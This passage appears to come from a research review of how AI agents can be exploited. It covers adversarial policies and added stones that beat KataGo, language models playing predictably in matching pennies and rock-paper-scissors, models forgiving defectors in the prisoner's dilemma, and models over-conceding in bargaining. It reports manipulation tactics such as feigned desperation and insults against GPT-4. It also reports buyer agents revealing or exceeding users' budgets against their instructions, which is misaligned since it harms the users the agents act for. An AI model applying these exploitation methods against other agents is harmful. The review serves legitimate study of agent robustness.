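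In April 2026, KataGo's public training project began using a larger and stronger network for self-play. The win rates above come from networks released by May 2024, so they may not hold for the new one. However, greater strength alone is weak evidence that a network is harder to exploit, since the May 2024 network was stronger than the December 2023 one and still lost most of its games to a new adversary.

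*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) extends the search for such weaknesses to games in which both players can gain. A partner in a cooperative game can always ruin the score by sabotage, which doesn't expose a weakness in the target, so the method looks for failures that don't depend on sabotage. In one test on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with the partner the method found. This case is less clear than KataGo's, because an agent trained only by self-play may cooperate badly with many other partners too.

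### Adding harmless stones

Lan and colleagues misled Go engines without playing against them. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that made no difference to who was winning, and checked whether the engine now chose a losing move. They counted a stone as harmless if a strong engine, using 800 rounds of search, rated placing it no higher than passing.

Adding two such stones could make KataGo play a losing move in 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games when KataGo used 50 rounds of search. The attack succeeded over 90% of the time against networks without search. Amateur players who were shown examples confirmed that the engine's move was obviously inferior in 90% of them.

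Wang and colleagues object that someone who can make an opponent play particular moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The altered positions show that an engine can blunder in positions very similar to ones it handles well, but not that an opponent could bring about such a position in a real game.

### The marks of a blind spot

A loss to an adversary shows a blind spot only if the target is strong in ordinary play. If the target is weak, the loss may just reflect general weakness. Strength is harder to establish for a language model than for KataGo. Blind spots are rare because a player that blundered badly in common positions wouldn't be strong.

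The error must also be **gross**, since no engine plays Go perfectly. Lan and colleagues note that some researchers use "blind spot" for brilliant moves that an engine misses but most humans would miss too. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which an all-knowing observer can choose when to hand some of the engine's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The engine fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. KataGo fails because even an amateur would almost always capture the stones inside the ring before losing the ring.

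Finally, **an opponent must be able to create the position through legal play**. Wang and colleagues' adversary can do this, but Lan and colleagues had to add the stones themselves.

The adversary's weakness against other players is evidence that it didn't win simply by being better. But an opponent doesn't have to be weak to exploit the blind spot, since Pelrine is a strong player and exploited it too.

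It also doesn't matter whether someone finds the weakness by training an adversary or by watching ordinary games. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness before they did. They do list rings among the known difficulties of Go engines, but nobody knew that an opponent could produce them reliably.

A weakness can count as a blind spot even if a patch removes it. A simple rule stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, while its trouble with rings came back in new forms after every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested. Persistence shows how hard a weakness is to remove. To establish persistence, researchers have to train a new adversary against the patched target and check that it exploits the same weakness, since it may win through a different one, as the superko adversary did.

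## Predictable play in games that call for randomness

KataGo loses at Go when it misses the best move in a position. Rock-paper-scissors has no best move because every move loses to some reply, so a player is safe only while its opponent can't predict its next move. Language models are bad at this kind of play unless they have a source of random numbers, and some stay predictable even then.

### Why patterns lose

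A player in matching pennies who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 a round to an opponent who wants a mismatch and always shows tails. Showing each side half the time removes this loss, but a player who does so by alternating loses every round once the opponent spots the pattern. Each move has to be unpredictable even to an opponent who has seen all the earlier ones.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves, with a prompt that gave the 50:50 equilibrium. When the models answered without reasoning first, the three larger ones split their moves very close to 50:50, but they did so by alternating between the two options. In some games one player won every round even though both players used each move equally often,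 so counting moves alone would not have revealed the predictable play.

### Tuning makes models easier to predict

Developers train a *base model* to continue text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, Peter West and Christopher Potts tested how tuning affects play against an adversary. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and four tuned versions of each. One of the four is Llama-Instruct, made by Llama's developer, Meta. The other three come from an open recipe called Tulu. Tulu-SFT learned from example answers, Tulu-DPO also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and Tulu-Full added reinforcement learning.

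Each model played 500 games of ten rounds against the program described earlier, which reads the model's move probabilities and counters the most likely move. The models also played hide-and-seek, in which the model picks a hiding place and the adversary searches the most likely one. With seven places, a hider who chooses at random escapes six times in seven. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

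| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

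The base model did best in every column but still did worse than random play, so tuning can't be the only cause of the poor play. Greater size improved the base model's results in both games but worsened Llama-Instruct's. The larger Llama-Instruct won 17.0% of its rock-paper-scissors rounds and lost 67.1%.

West and Potts traced the losses in rock-paper-scissors to uneven move probabilities. The base models typically gave their most likely move a probability of about one half, while the larger Llama-Instruct sometimes gave its own a probability close to one. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people are, but the base models did not consistently show this pattern.

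These scores may understate the weakness, because the adversary counters the model's most likely move, which is not always the best response. If a model plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 39% and paper 21%, the adversary plays paper and gains only 0.01 a round on average, when playing rock would gain 0.18.

Later work supports the link with tuning. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to pick options with stated probabilities and measured how much of the probability was misplaced, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of training, the error was 0.236 in the base model and rose at each of three tuning stages, to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. Further training does not always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on far more text, but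 without instruction tuning, had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

### Opponents that see only the moves

The adversary in these games could see the probabilities behind the model's moves. An ordinary opponent sees only the moves and might not find the pattern in time, but experiments with weaker adversaries suggest that the moves alone are often enough to find it.

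Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, held a tournament among six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each pair played three 50-round matches of a modified rock-paper-scissors. Rock scored 4 points to 0 against scissors, other wins scored 3 to 1, and each player got 2 for a tie, so the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. A player who uses each move a third of the time is exploitable, because an opponent who always plays rock averages 2.33 points a round to the player's 1.67.

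Both the models and the people in an earlier experiment chose each move about a third of the time. This is weak evidence of bad play, because the prompt gave only the order of the payoffs, with winning highest and losing lowest, and players had to learn the amounts as they went.

The order of the moves is more revealing. The next move depended on whether the player had just won, tied or lost in 63 of 126 model runs and for 36 of 90 people. After a loss, GPT-4o and o1 switched more than 70% of the time to the move that would have beaten their opponent's last one. After losing with rock to paper, for example, they usually played scissors, so the opponent could usually win again by playing rock.

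Zheng and colleagues also had the models play two scripted bots, one of which happened to follow almost exactly this plan. After winning with paper it switched to rock 80% of the time, after winning with rock it switched to scissors, and so on. After a loss it usually repeated its move. Over 50 rounds, it won an average of 6.44 more than the models. The other bot usually repeated a winning move, so the models' habit succeeded against it, and they finished 4.50 rounds ahead. People beat both bots, while the models hardly changed their behaviour between the two.

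A player choosing each move at random would have won and lost equally often against either bot, so the models lost to the first one only because they were predictable. Reasoning didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worst, finishing an average of 20.33 rounds behind the bot, while Claude 3.7, which also reasoned at length, finished 0.67 ahead. Each average comes from only three matches, so the models' ranking could easily change with more play.

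Bots that look for patterns in their opponent's moves also beat language models. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested a model in 100-round matches against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs written by hobbyists. The programs could see all earlier moves, but the model could not. The model lost consistently when the prompt let it choose freely, and it lost by less when the prompt told it to choose at random.

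An opponent can also practise on another copy of the same model. In Foster's lopsided matching pennies, each of the three commercial models faced an opponent that chose its move after seeing just five of the model's replies to the same prompt. When the models had no random-number tool, the opponent still earned between 16% and 26% more than its equilibrium payoff. A real opponent might not know the target's exact prompt, but rewording and reordering the options made little difference to how these three models played once the prizes favoured one move.

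### Working out the mixture, then picking one move

The models in West and Potts's experiment answered without reasoning first. One might expect a model that does reason first to recognise that it should play randomly, and then to do so. Models have been able to recognise this for years.

Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, asked Mistral v0.3, a small open model, for the equilibrium of matching pennies, and it correctly answered 50:50. But over 1,000 plays it chose heads 77.9% of the time, and 81.6% when the prompt told it to play the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors it never played paper, so an opponent could have gained 0.48 a round by always playing rock. When told to play the equilibrium, it chose scissors 74.6% of the time, and an opponent who always played rock could have gained 0.56 a round.

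These results are old, as is the finding in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) that Llama-3 answered heads in all 660 of its coin flips at temperatures up to 1. But newer models have the same difficulty. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026), eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were asked to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions, one number per request. Ten of the eleven failed on every distribution. With 1,000 draws each, the tests could detect deviations too small to be worth much to an opponent, so failing them shows that a model is imperfect but doesn't show how badly it would lose.

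The failure is often large. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and it chose the first one every time. When they asked it to write down the probabilities instead, its figures were nearly exact. Asking it to reason step by step helped little. Raising the temperature wouldn't have solved the problem either, because on some tasks the model favoured one answer so strongly that a 70:30 split would have required a temperature near 17, while the provider allows at most 2.

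Foster's November 2026 experiment is the best test of reasoning because it used recent models and a game in which they had to work out the right probabilities themselves. When the prize multiplier was 8, all six models playing Row chose Top in at least 95% of their replies after reasoning, although the equilibrium is still an even split. In the original experiment with people, 96% chose Top.

Claude Haiku 5.5 departed from equilibrium by choosing Top 95% of the time. Against an opponent that always played Right, it would earn 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05 times the base prize, although it could have guaranteed itself 1.875. The opponent would earn 1.95, 30% more than its equilibrium payoff.

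Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning to see where it went wrong. All 48 sampled replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku worked out an equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single move. Some chose the move with the higher probability in the mixture, as if the most likely move were the correct answer. One Gemma reply described equilibrium play as flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

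A single such choice isn't obviously a mistake, because both moves earn the same on average if the opponent plays its part of the equilibrium. The model can then pick either move for any reason, but other copies of it pick for the same reason. Two copies of Haiku playing Row at the highest prize chose the same move 90% of the time, whereas two equilibrium players would match half the time. An opponent who has watched one copy can therefore predict another copy's move.

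Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent that specified the probability of each letter, to separate choosing the right probabilities from carrying them out. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the more likely letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Gemma often described an imaginary random draw in its reasoning but never picked the less likely letter. For Qwen3.8, reasoning raised the average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

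Showing the models their own earlier choices replaced one pattern with another. Five of the six came close to the 50:50 target by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the same alternation.

### Giving the model a random number

A model can write a program to randomize its moves, but this fixes the weakness only if the program uses the right probabilities. Silva's model could write a short program that played standard matching pennies correctly. When Silva changed a prize so that the model should have played heads only one time in five, its program still chose heads half the time.

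Foster offered the six newer models an optional tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The gains below are the amounts an opponent earned above its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes. The last column gives the share of decisions in which the model used the tool when the prize multiplier was 8.

| Model | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool | Use of tool at highest multiplier |
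|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5% | 3.9% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 93% |

The tool made every model harder to exploit. An opponent's remaining gain against Haiku and Luna was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, Foster collected fewer replies from the commercial models, and the data can't rule out that an opponent who knew Haiku's exact probabilities would gain as much as 14%.

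The other models failed in two ways. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions when the game was symmetrical, so that neither move looked better, but hardly ever when Row's prize for Top was larger. Nemotron nearly always used the tool, but often with the wrong probabilities. As Column at the highest multiplier, it chose Left 31% of the time, while the equilibrium rate was 12.5%. When Foster's prompt stated the probabilities, all six models used the tool almost every time, and their moves matched those probabilities about as closely as random sampling allows.

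An opponent's gain can also greatly understate the agent's loss. With the tool available, Gemini as Column still chose Right in nearly every reply. At the highest multiplier, an opponent can respond with Bottom and earn 2 instead of 1.875, a gain of under 7%. Gemini then gets 1, a third less than the 1.5 it could have guaranteed itself.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested whether models would use random moves suggested to them. Each player has seven horses of different speeds and races them one at a time, using each horse once. Choosing randomly among the remaining horses is an equilibrium, though this isn't obvious from the rules. Before each race, the system suggested a random horse, which the model could accept or ignore. The weaker of the five models mostly ignored the suggestion, even when the prompt explained that random play was the equilibrium. The stronger models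 followed it more often after this explanation, especially against each other. Against weaker opponents, they stopped randomising and exploited the opponents' patterns, which can earn more than random play but leaves a player open to being exploited in turn.

Models can also produce usable randomness without a tool. Misaki and Akiba told a model to write a random string and calculate its choice from it. For rock-paper-scissors, the model can add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by three, and use the remainder to pick its move. The string "k7Qz", for example, has codes 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365 and leave a remainder of 2. With this method, the model scored close to zero on average against the ten pattern-seeking programs.

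Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o follow a sampling procedure in writing, and it still failed. They attribute this to the procedure's reliance on a single random number, because the model's random numbers were biased. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, it gave 42 in 78% of its replies. A long string depends less on any one biased choice because it combines many small sources of chance. Misaki and Akiba prove that if the characters are independent and none is too biased, the error in the final choice shrinks rapidly as the string grows. The method is less reliable in small models, which can get the arithmetic wrong, and in any model that uses only the first character of its string.

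Neither a tool nor a random string helps a model that aims for the wrong probabilities. When the correct probabilities are known, Foster recommends putting them in the prompt along with the tool.

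## Cooperation with opponents who defect

Whether a player can be exploited in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on how it responds to defection. A random-number tool doesn't help, because a player can do well even if its opponent predicts every move. Tit-for-tat, for example, is completely predictable, but a defector gains almost nothing from it.

### Reciprocity and forgiveness

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes simple strategies with two numbers: *p*, the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates, and *q*, the probability of cooperating after the opponent defects. Reciprocity is *p* − *q*. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that always cooperates or always defects, because that player's moves don't depend on the opponent's. Forgiveness is *q*. It is 1 for an unconditional cooperator and 0 for tit-for-tat, which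 defects in the round after any defection. "Generous" tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes cooperates after defection.

A harsher strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. The table shows what three strategies earn over ten rounds. Like most of the newer experiments, it uses the payoffs from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Each player earns 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0.

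| Target's strategy | Opponent always defects | Opponent defects once, then always cooperates | Opponent defects once, then copies the target's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 29 | 25 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 45 | 13 |

Unconditional cooperation does very badly against a constant defector but loses only 3 points to a single defection. Grim trigger, which defects for the rest of the game once the opponent has defected, gains points if the opponent keeps cooperating. If the opponent retaliates, both players end up with 13 points instead of about 30 each. Grim trigger is then a serious mistake, but the opponent has not exploited the target, because both lose equally.

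An opponent can also defect regularly but not in every round. Suppose the target always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and forgives a defection with probability *q*. An opponent that always cooperates earns 3 a round. One that always defects averages 1 + 4*q*, which is more than 3 only if *q* is above one half. One that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 5 in the rounds when it defects and an average of 3*q* in the others, so it averages more than 3 a round if *q* is above one third. If the target forgives 40% of defections, constant defection averages 2.6 a round and alternating averages 3.1.

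### Older models against simple scripts

In the version of their study published in 2025, Akata and colleagues had five models play ten rounds against each of two opponents. One always defected, and the other defected in the first round and cooperated afterwards. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points, mutual defection gave each 5, and a lone defector got 10 while the other player got 0. A player could guarantee itself at least 50 points by always defecting, while two players who always cooperated would earn 80 each. Two of the models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were early OpenAI models.

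| Model | Defections against the constant defector | Model's points | Constant defector's points | Model's points against the one-time defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 72 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 72 |
| text-davinci-003 | 40% | 20 | 80 | 74 |
| Claude 2 | 80% | 40 | 60 | 88 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 45 | 55 | 90 |

An opponent that always defected exploited Llama 2 but not GPT-4. It scored 20 points more against Llama 2 than it would have through mutual cooperation, and 25 points less against GPT-4.

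GPT-4 cooperated in the first round against the one-time defector and then never again. It earned 90 points and the opponent earned 10, whereas a forgiving player would have earned 72. Both players knew the number of rounds, so permanent defection was the equilibrium, but GPT-4 can't have been defecting for that reason, because it cooperated in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. Its response to a defection depended partly on what the researchers told it about the other player. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected throughout and so maximised its points. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating after the defection.

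Ten rounds may be too few to show whether a model will resume cooperating with an opponent that defects. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, ran games of 100 rounds and repeated each one 100 times. Against a constant defector, Llama 2 began to defect consistently after five to ten rounds. But if the prompt contained the whole history, its cooperation soon rose again, and after about round 50 it was cooperating fully. With only the last ten rounds in the prompt, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favours positive-sounding options and has trouble using long prompts. GPT-3.5 turned to defection much more slowly than Llama 2, while Llama 3 kept defecting however much history the prompt contained.

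In the main experiment, each opponent cooperated at random at a fixed rate. Llama 2 rarely cooperated with opponents that cooperated in up to 40% of rounds, but switched abruptly to almost unconditional cooperation when opponents cooperated in more than about 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with opponents that mostly defected. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with an opponent that never defected, but cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every other opponent.

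Llama 3, which Fontana and colleagues describe as exploitative, came closest to playing well. The prompt asked for as many points as possible, and because the opponents' moves did not depend on the model's, defecting was the better choice in every round, however often the opponent defected. The models had no evidence of this at the start, but a hundred rounds provided plenty.

Llama 2's tolerance also means that occasional defection can be a better attack than constant defection. The model soon punished an opponent that always defected, at least when it was given a short history. With Axelrod's payoffs, an opponent that defected in 30% of rounds against a player who kept cooperating would score 60 points more over 100 rounds than if it had always cooperated, and the cooperator would score 90 fewer.

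*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports better results. In games that lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, its models moved towards defection against Axelrod-style strategies that defected a lot. They built up wins more slowly against strategies that adapted to them, possibly because their play had patterns those opponents could exploit. When a cooperative opponent switched to defection partway through a game, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. The paper calls this recovery a return to a balanced response, but cooperating more with an opponent that is now defecting only loses points. The paper doesn't name the models, and it contradicts itself on whether they adapted faster or slower than its ten human players, so its results are weak evidence either way.

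### Newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The scripted opponents used 13 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models had access to the game length and the full history.

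Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates aren't quite comparable, because the nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, while the other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. A model's cooperation rate after each kind of move by its opponent is a better guide to whether it can be exploited. The last two columns of the table show estimates of what an opponent would earn per round in the standard prisoner's dilemma if the model reacted only to the opponent's last move and cooperated at the rates Affonso found.

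| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Opponent's points from always cooperating | Opponent's points from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
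| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 1.45 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |

The estimates are rough because Affonso's rates combine all ten cooperation games and many opponents, and each frontier model played each scripted opponent only once per game. Even so, none of the 25 models forgave more than about a quarter of defections, so none cooperated unconditionally, as Llama 2 did in 2023. Against the first four models in the table, an opponent earns more by cooperating. Against the last four, it earns more by defecting. One of these, GPT-5 Nano, almost never rewards cooperation, so an opponent that defects is protecting itself, and the model loses almost nothing. The other three, DeepSeek R1, Ministral and Llama 3.3, are too forgiving of defectors and reward cooperators too little. Against an opponent that always defects, each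 of the three would earn 0.20 to 0.25 points less per round than by always defecting.

Of the models that usually reward cooperation, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the least forgiving: they forgive only 0.3% and 0.4% of defections, respectively. A single mistaken defection could leave one of them and a reciprocating opponent defecting for the rest of the game, as with grim trigger. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperate with any opponent. Two such players miss nearly all the gains from cooperation, even though neither exploits the other.

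Forgiveness has fallen in two families of small models, but cooperation with cooperators has fallen in one and risen in the other. GPT-4o Mini forgave 18.3% of defections, GPT-4.1 Mini 5.6% and GPT-5 Mini 2.8%, while their cooperation with cooperators fell from 67.2% to 62.9% and then to 10.5%. In Google's Flash series, cooperation with cooperators rose from 12.5% in Gemini 2.0 to 54.0% in 2.5 and 83.6% in Gemini 3, but forgiveness had fallen to 0.3% by Gemini 3. Size also matters, since GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than the smaller models in its family. All these models are older than the ones in Foster's experiment, so these results don't show whether the trend has continued.

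In the final round, where defection goes unpunished, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell to zero from 54.1% in the round before. A last-round defector would exploit Claude, so cooperation like Claude's is robust to endgame exploitation, as Affonso describes it, only from its partner's point of view. The defector would gain only 2 points, however, in a game worth about 30.

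Some small open models still cooperate in almost any circumstances. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), versions of Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated in nearly every round. People cooperated more with a fixed opponent, who could repay them, than with shuffled opponents, while the models as a group cooperated slightly less. This suggests weak reciprocity, though high cooperation alone doesn't show how a model would treat a defector.

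Other models detect when an opponent is too generous. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) analyzed, sentence by sentence, the reasoning of a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In one game against an unconditional cooperator, the estimated probability that the model would defect rose sharply once it had concluded that its opponent always cooperated.

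### When a model sees only one round

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked for single decisions. They told each model the outcome of the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes. They also asked each model for an opening move 50 times. From these answers one can calculate how a model would play against any opponent.

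After cooperating with a defector, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always defected, while Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times in 50. Against a constant defector, a model's defection leads to a round of mutual defection, and its next move matters as much. GPT-4o kept defecting after mutual defection. Claude always returned to cooperation, so it would cooperate with a constant defector in every other round. Over ten rounds, Claude would earn 5 points, half of what it could guarantee itself by always defecting, and the defector would earn 30, the same as from mutual cooperation. GPT-5 mixed two well-known strategies that both alternate in this way. In the long run, Llama would cooperate with a constant defector in about 43% of rounds and Gemini in about 30%.

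These calculations probably overstate the weakness. One round of mutual defection doesn't show whether the opponent has defected all along, so trying to restart cooperation may be sensible for a model given only that round. Later Claude models, which were given the full history in Affonso's matches, forgave fewer than 9% of defections.

Pal and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but in Affonso's games it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Pal and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and used one game, while Affonso set it to 1 and pooled ten games. With differences this large, neither result is a reliable guide to how Llama 3.3 would behave under other conditions.

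### Whether models recognise the game

The prisoner's dilemma is so famous that models may be repeating advice about it from their training data. If so, a model that resists defectors in these experiments might not do so in an ordinary business relationship, where nobody names the game. This concern is strongest for *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, whose prompt names the game and calls the moves "cooperate" and "defect".

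The other large studies removed these clues. Akata and colleagues used three pairs of letters for the moves, changed their order, replaced points with dollars or coins, and tried two cover stories. GPT-4 remained unforgiving. In the tests that varied the letters and the currency, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds against the one-time defector, except in two versions that used coins. Affonso chose at random from six pairs of letters, and Pal and colleagues called the moves L and R and avoided all the game's usual terms. The models' reciprocity and unforgiving play therefore don't depend on the familiar names.

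A model may still recognise the game from its payoffs. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's written reasoning identified an iterated prisoner's dilemma although the prompt hadn't named it. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning, flipping the payoff table took it from never defecting in the first round to defecting 70% of the time. With reasoning, it defected only 35% of the time, because it had decided which game it was playing and followed the usual advice to cooperate. Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model, kept cooperating almost every time and didn't examine the new payoffs.

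Changing the payoffs is therefore a better test than changing the names, and it can show when a habit becomes exploitable. Pal and colleagues gave players 10 points each for mutual cooperation, *x* each for mutual defection, and 10 + *x* to a lone defector, whose opponent got 0. As *x* rose towards 10, GPT-5 cooperated less and approached constant defection. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy for every value of *x* below 10. Against a constant defector, that strategy would cooperate in every other round, giving the defector an average of 5 + *x* points a round. This is more than the 10 from mutual cooperation when *x* is above 5. When *x* is 9, the defector would average 14 points a round and Claude would average 4.5, although Claude could guarantee itself 9 by always defecting.

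## Conceding too much in bargaining

A buyer has to hold out before it agrees to a price, because it usually can't correct a poor one afterward, whereas a player who cooperates with a defector can correct the mistake in the next round. Some concession is necessary, since two players who stick to their opening offers rarely reach a deal. A player **over-concedes** when it gives the other side more of the surplus than a deal required. It can do this by opening close to its own limit, by moving too far in its first few offers, by revealing its limit, or by going beyond its limit to close the deal.

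### What over-concession looks like

A negotiation in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* shows the first three mistakes. The buyer, a small open model called Qwen3-30B, had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne listed at $70. It didn't know that the bottle had cost the seller $23.24. The buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56 and called this its "max budget". The seller accepted, and the buyer kept none of the $32.76 surplus.

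After the researchers trained the same model to bargain, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, and bought the bottle at that price. It kept $26 of the surplus, or 79%. The untrained buyer had therefore paid at least $26 more than it needed to.

Bergemann and colleagues measure each concession as a share of the remaining distance to the player's limit. For a buyer with limit *b* who raises its offer from *p*₁ to *p*₂, this is (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/(*b* − *p*₁). The untrained buyer raised its offer from $50 to its limit of $56, a concession of 100%. The trained buyer conceded 15/46, or 33%, and then 5/31, or 16%. Shrinking concessions like these can make a seller think the buyer is near its limit, even if it isn't.

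*The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a user who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The user's agent agreed to pay $900.

### Early experiments

In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues found that a model prompted to feign desperation earned 20% more against an ordinary copy of GPT-4. Insults also raised payoffs. In one example game, one player has $100 to divide, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. After the second player mocks an offer of $50, the proposed amount rises to $60.

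GPT-4 gave more to an opponent that pretended to be in trouble than to one that didn't, so general generosity can't explain the difference. However, prompting a model to act desperate may also make it ask for more or hold out longer, so pity may not explain all of the 20% difference.

Negotiations among several parties give an adversary more ways to interfere. In 2023 experiments with six parties and five issues, Abdelnabi and colleagues found that a greedy player could pull the final deal towards its own preferences, and that greedy or hostile players made agreement less likely. Only the first effect involves concession, because when a saboteur blocks an agreement, the others may lose a lot without conceding anything.

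Davidson et al. (2024) found that even the strongest models they tested sometimes lost to weaker ones. The models also often accepted offers that were worse than others available to them, which is a clearer mistake than settling for a small share of the surplus.

### Budgets that buyers reveal or break

*The Automated but Risky Game*, by Zhu and colleagues, tested how well nine models kept to a user's budget. The models bargained over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and each played both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no deal could satisfy both sides.

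*The Automated but Risky Game* reports that, as buyers, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget 11.76% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.25%. Stronger models did so less often (2.18% for GPT-4.1 and 2.73% for o3). GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, 0.36%, but it also made unusually few deals, so it had fewer chances to overspend. When selling, Qwen2.5-7B also accepted prices below cost in almost 18.5% of cases at the lowest budget.

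The low rates are uncertain because GPT-4o extracted the offered price, and whether the buyer accepted it, from the conversations. A few errors could have produced some of these violations or hidden others.

Among buyers whose budgets were at or above the retail price, some paid more than that price, though none went over budget. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these negotiations and found that the seller often asked for the buyer's budget early on. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller then raised the price towards that figure. The buyer accepted without objecting, even though its prompt included the retail price. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the two DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way.

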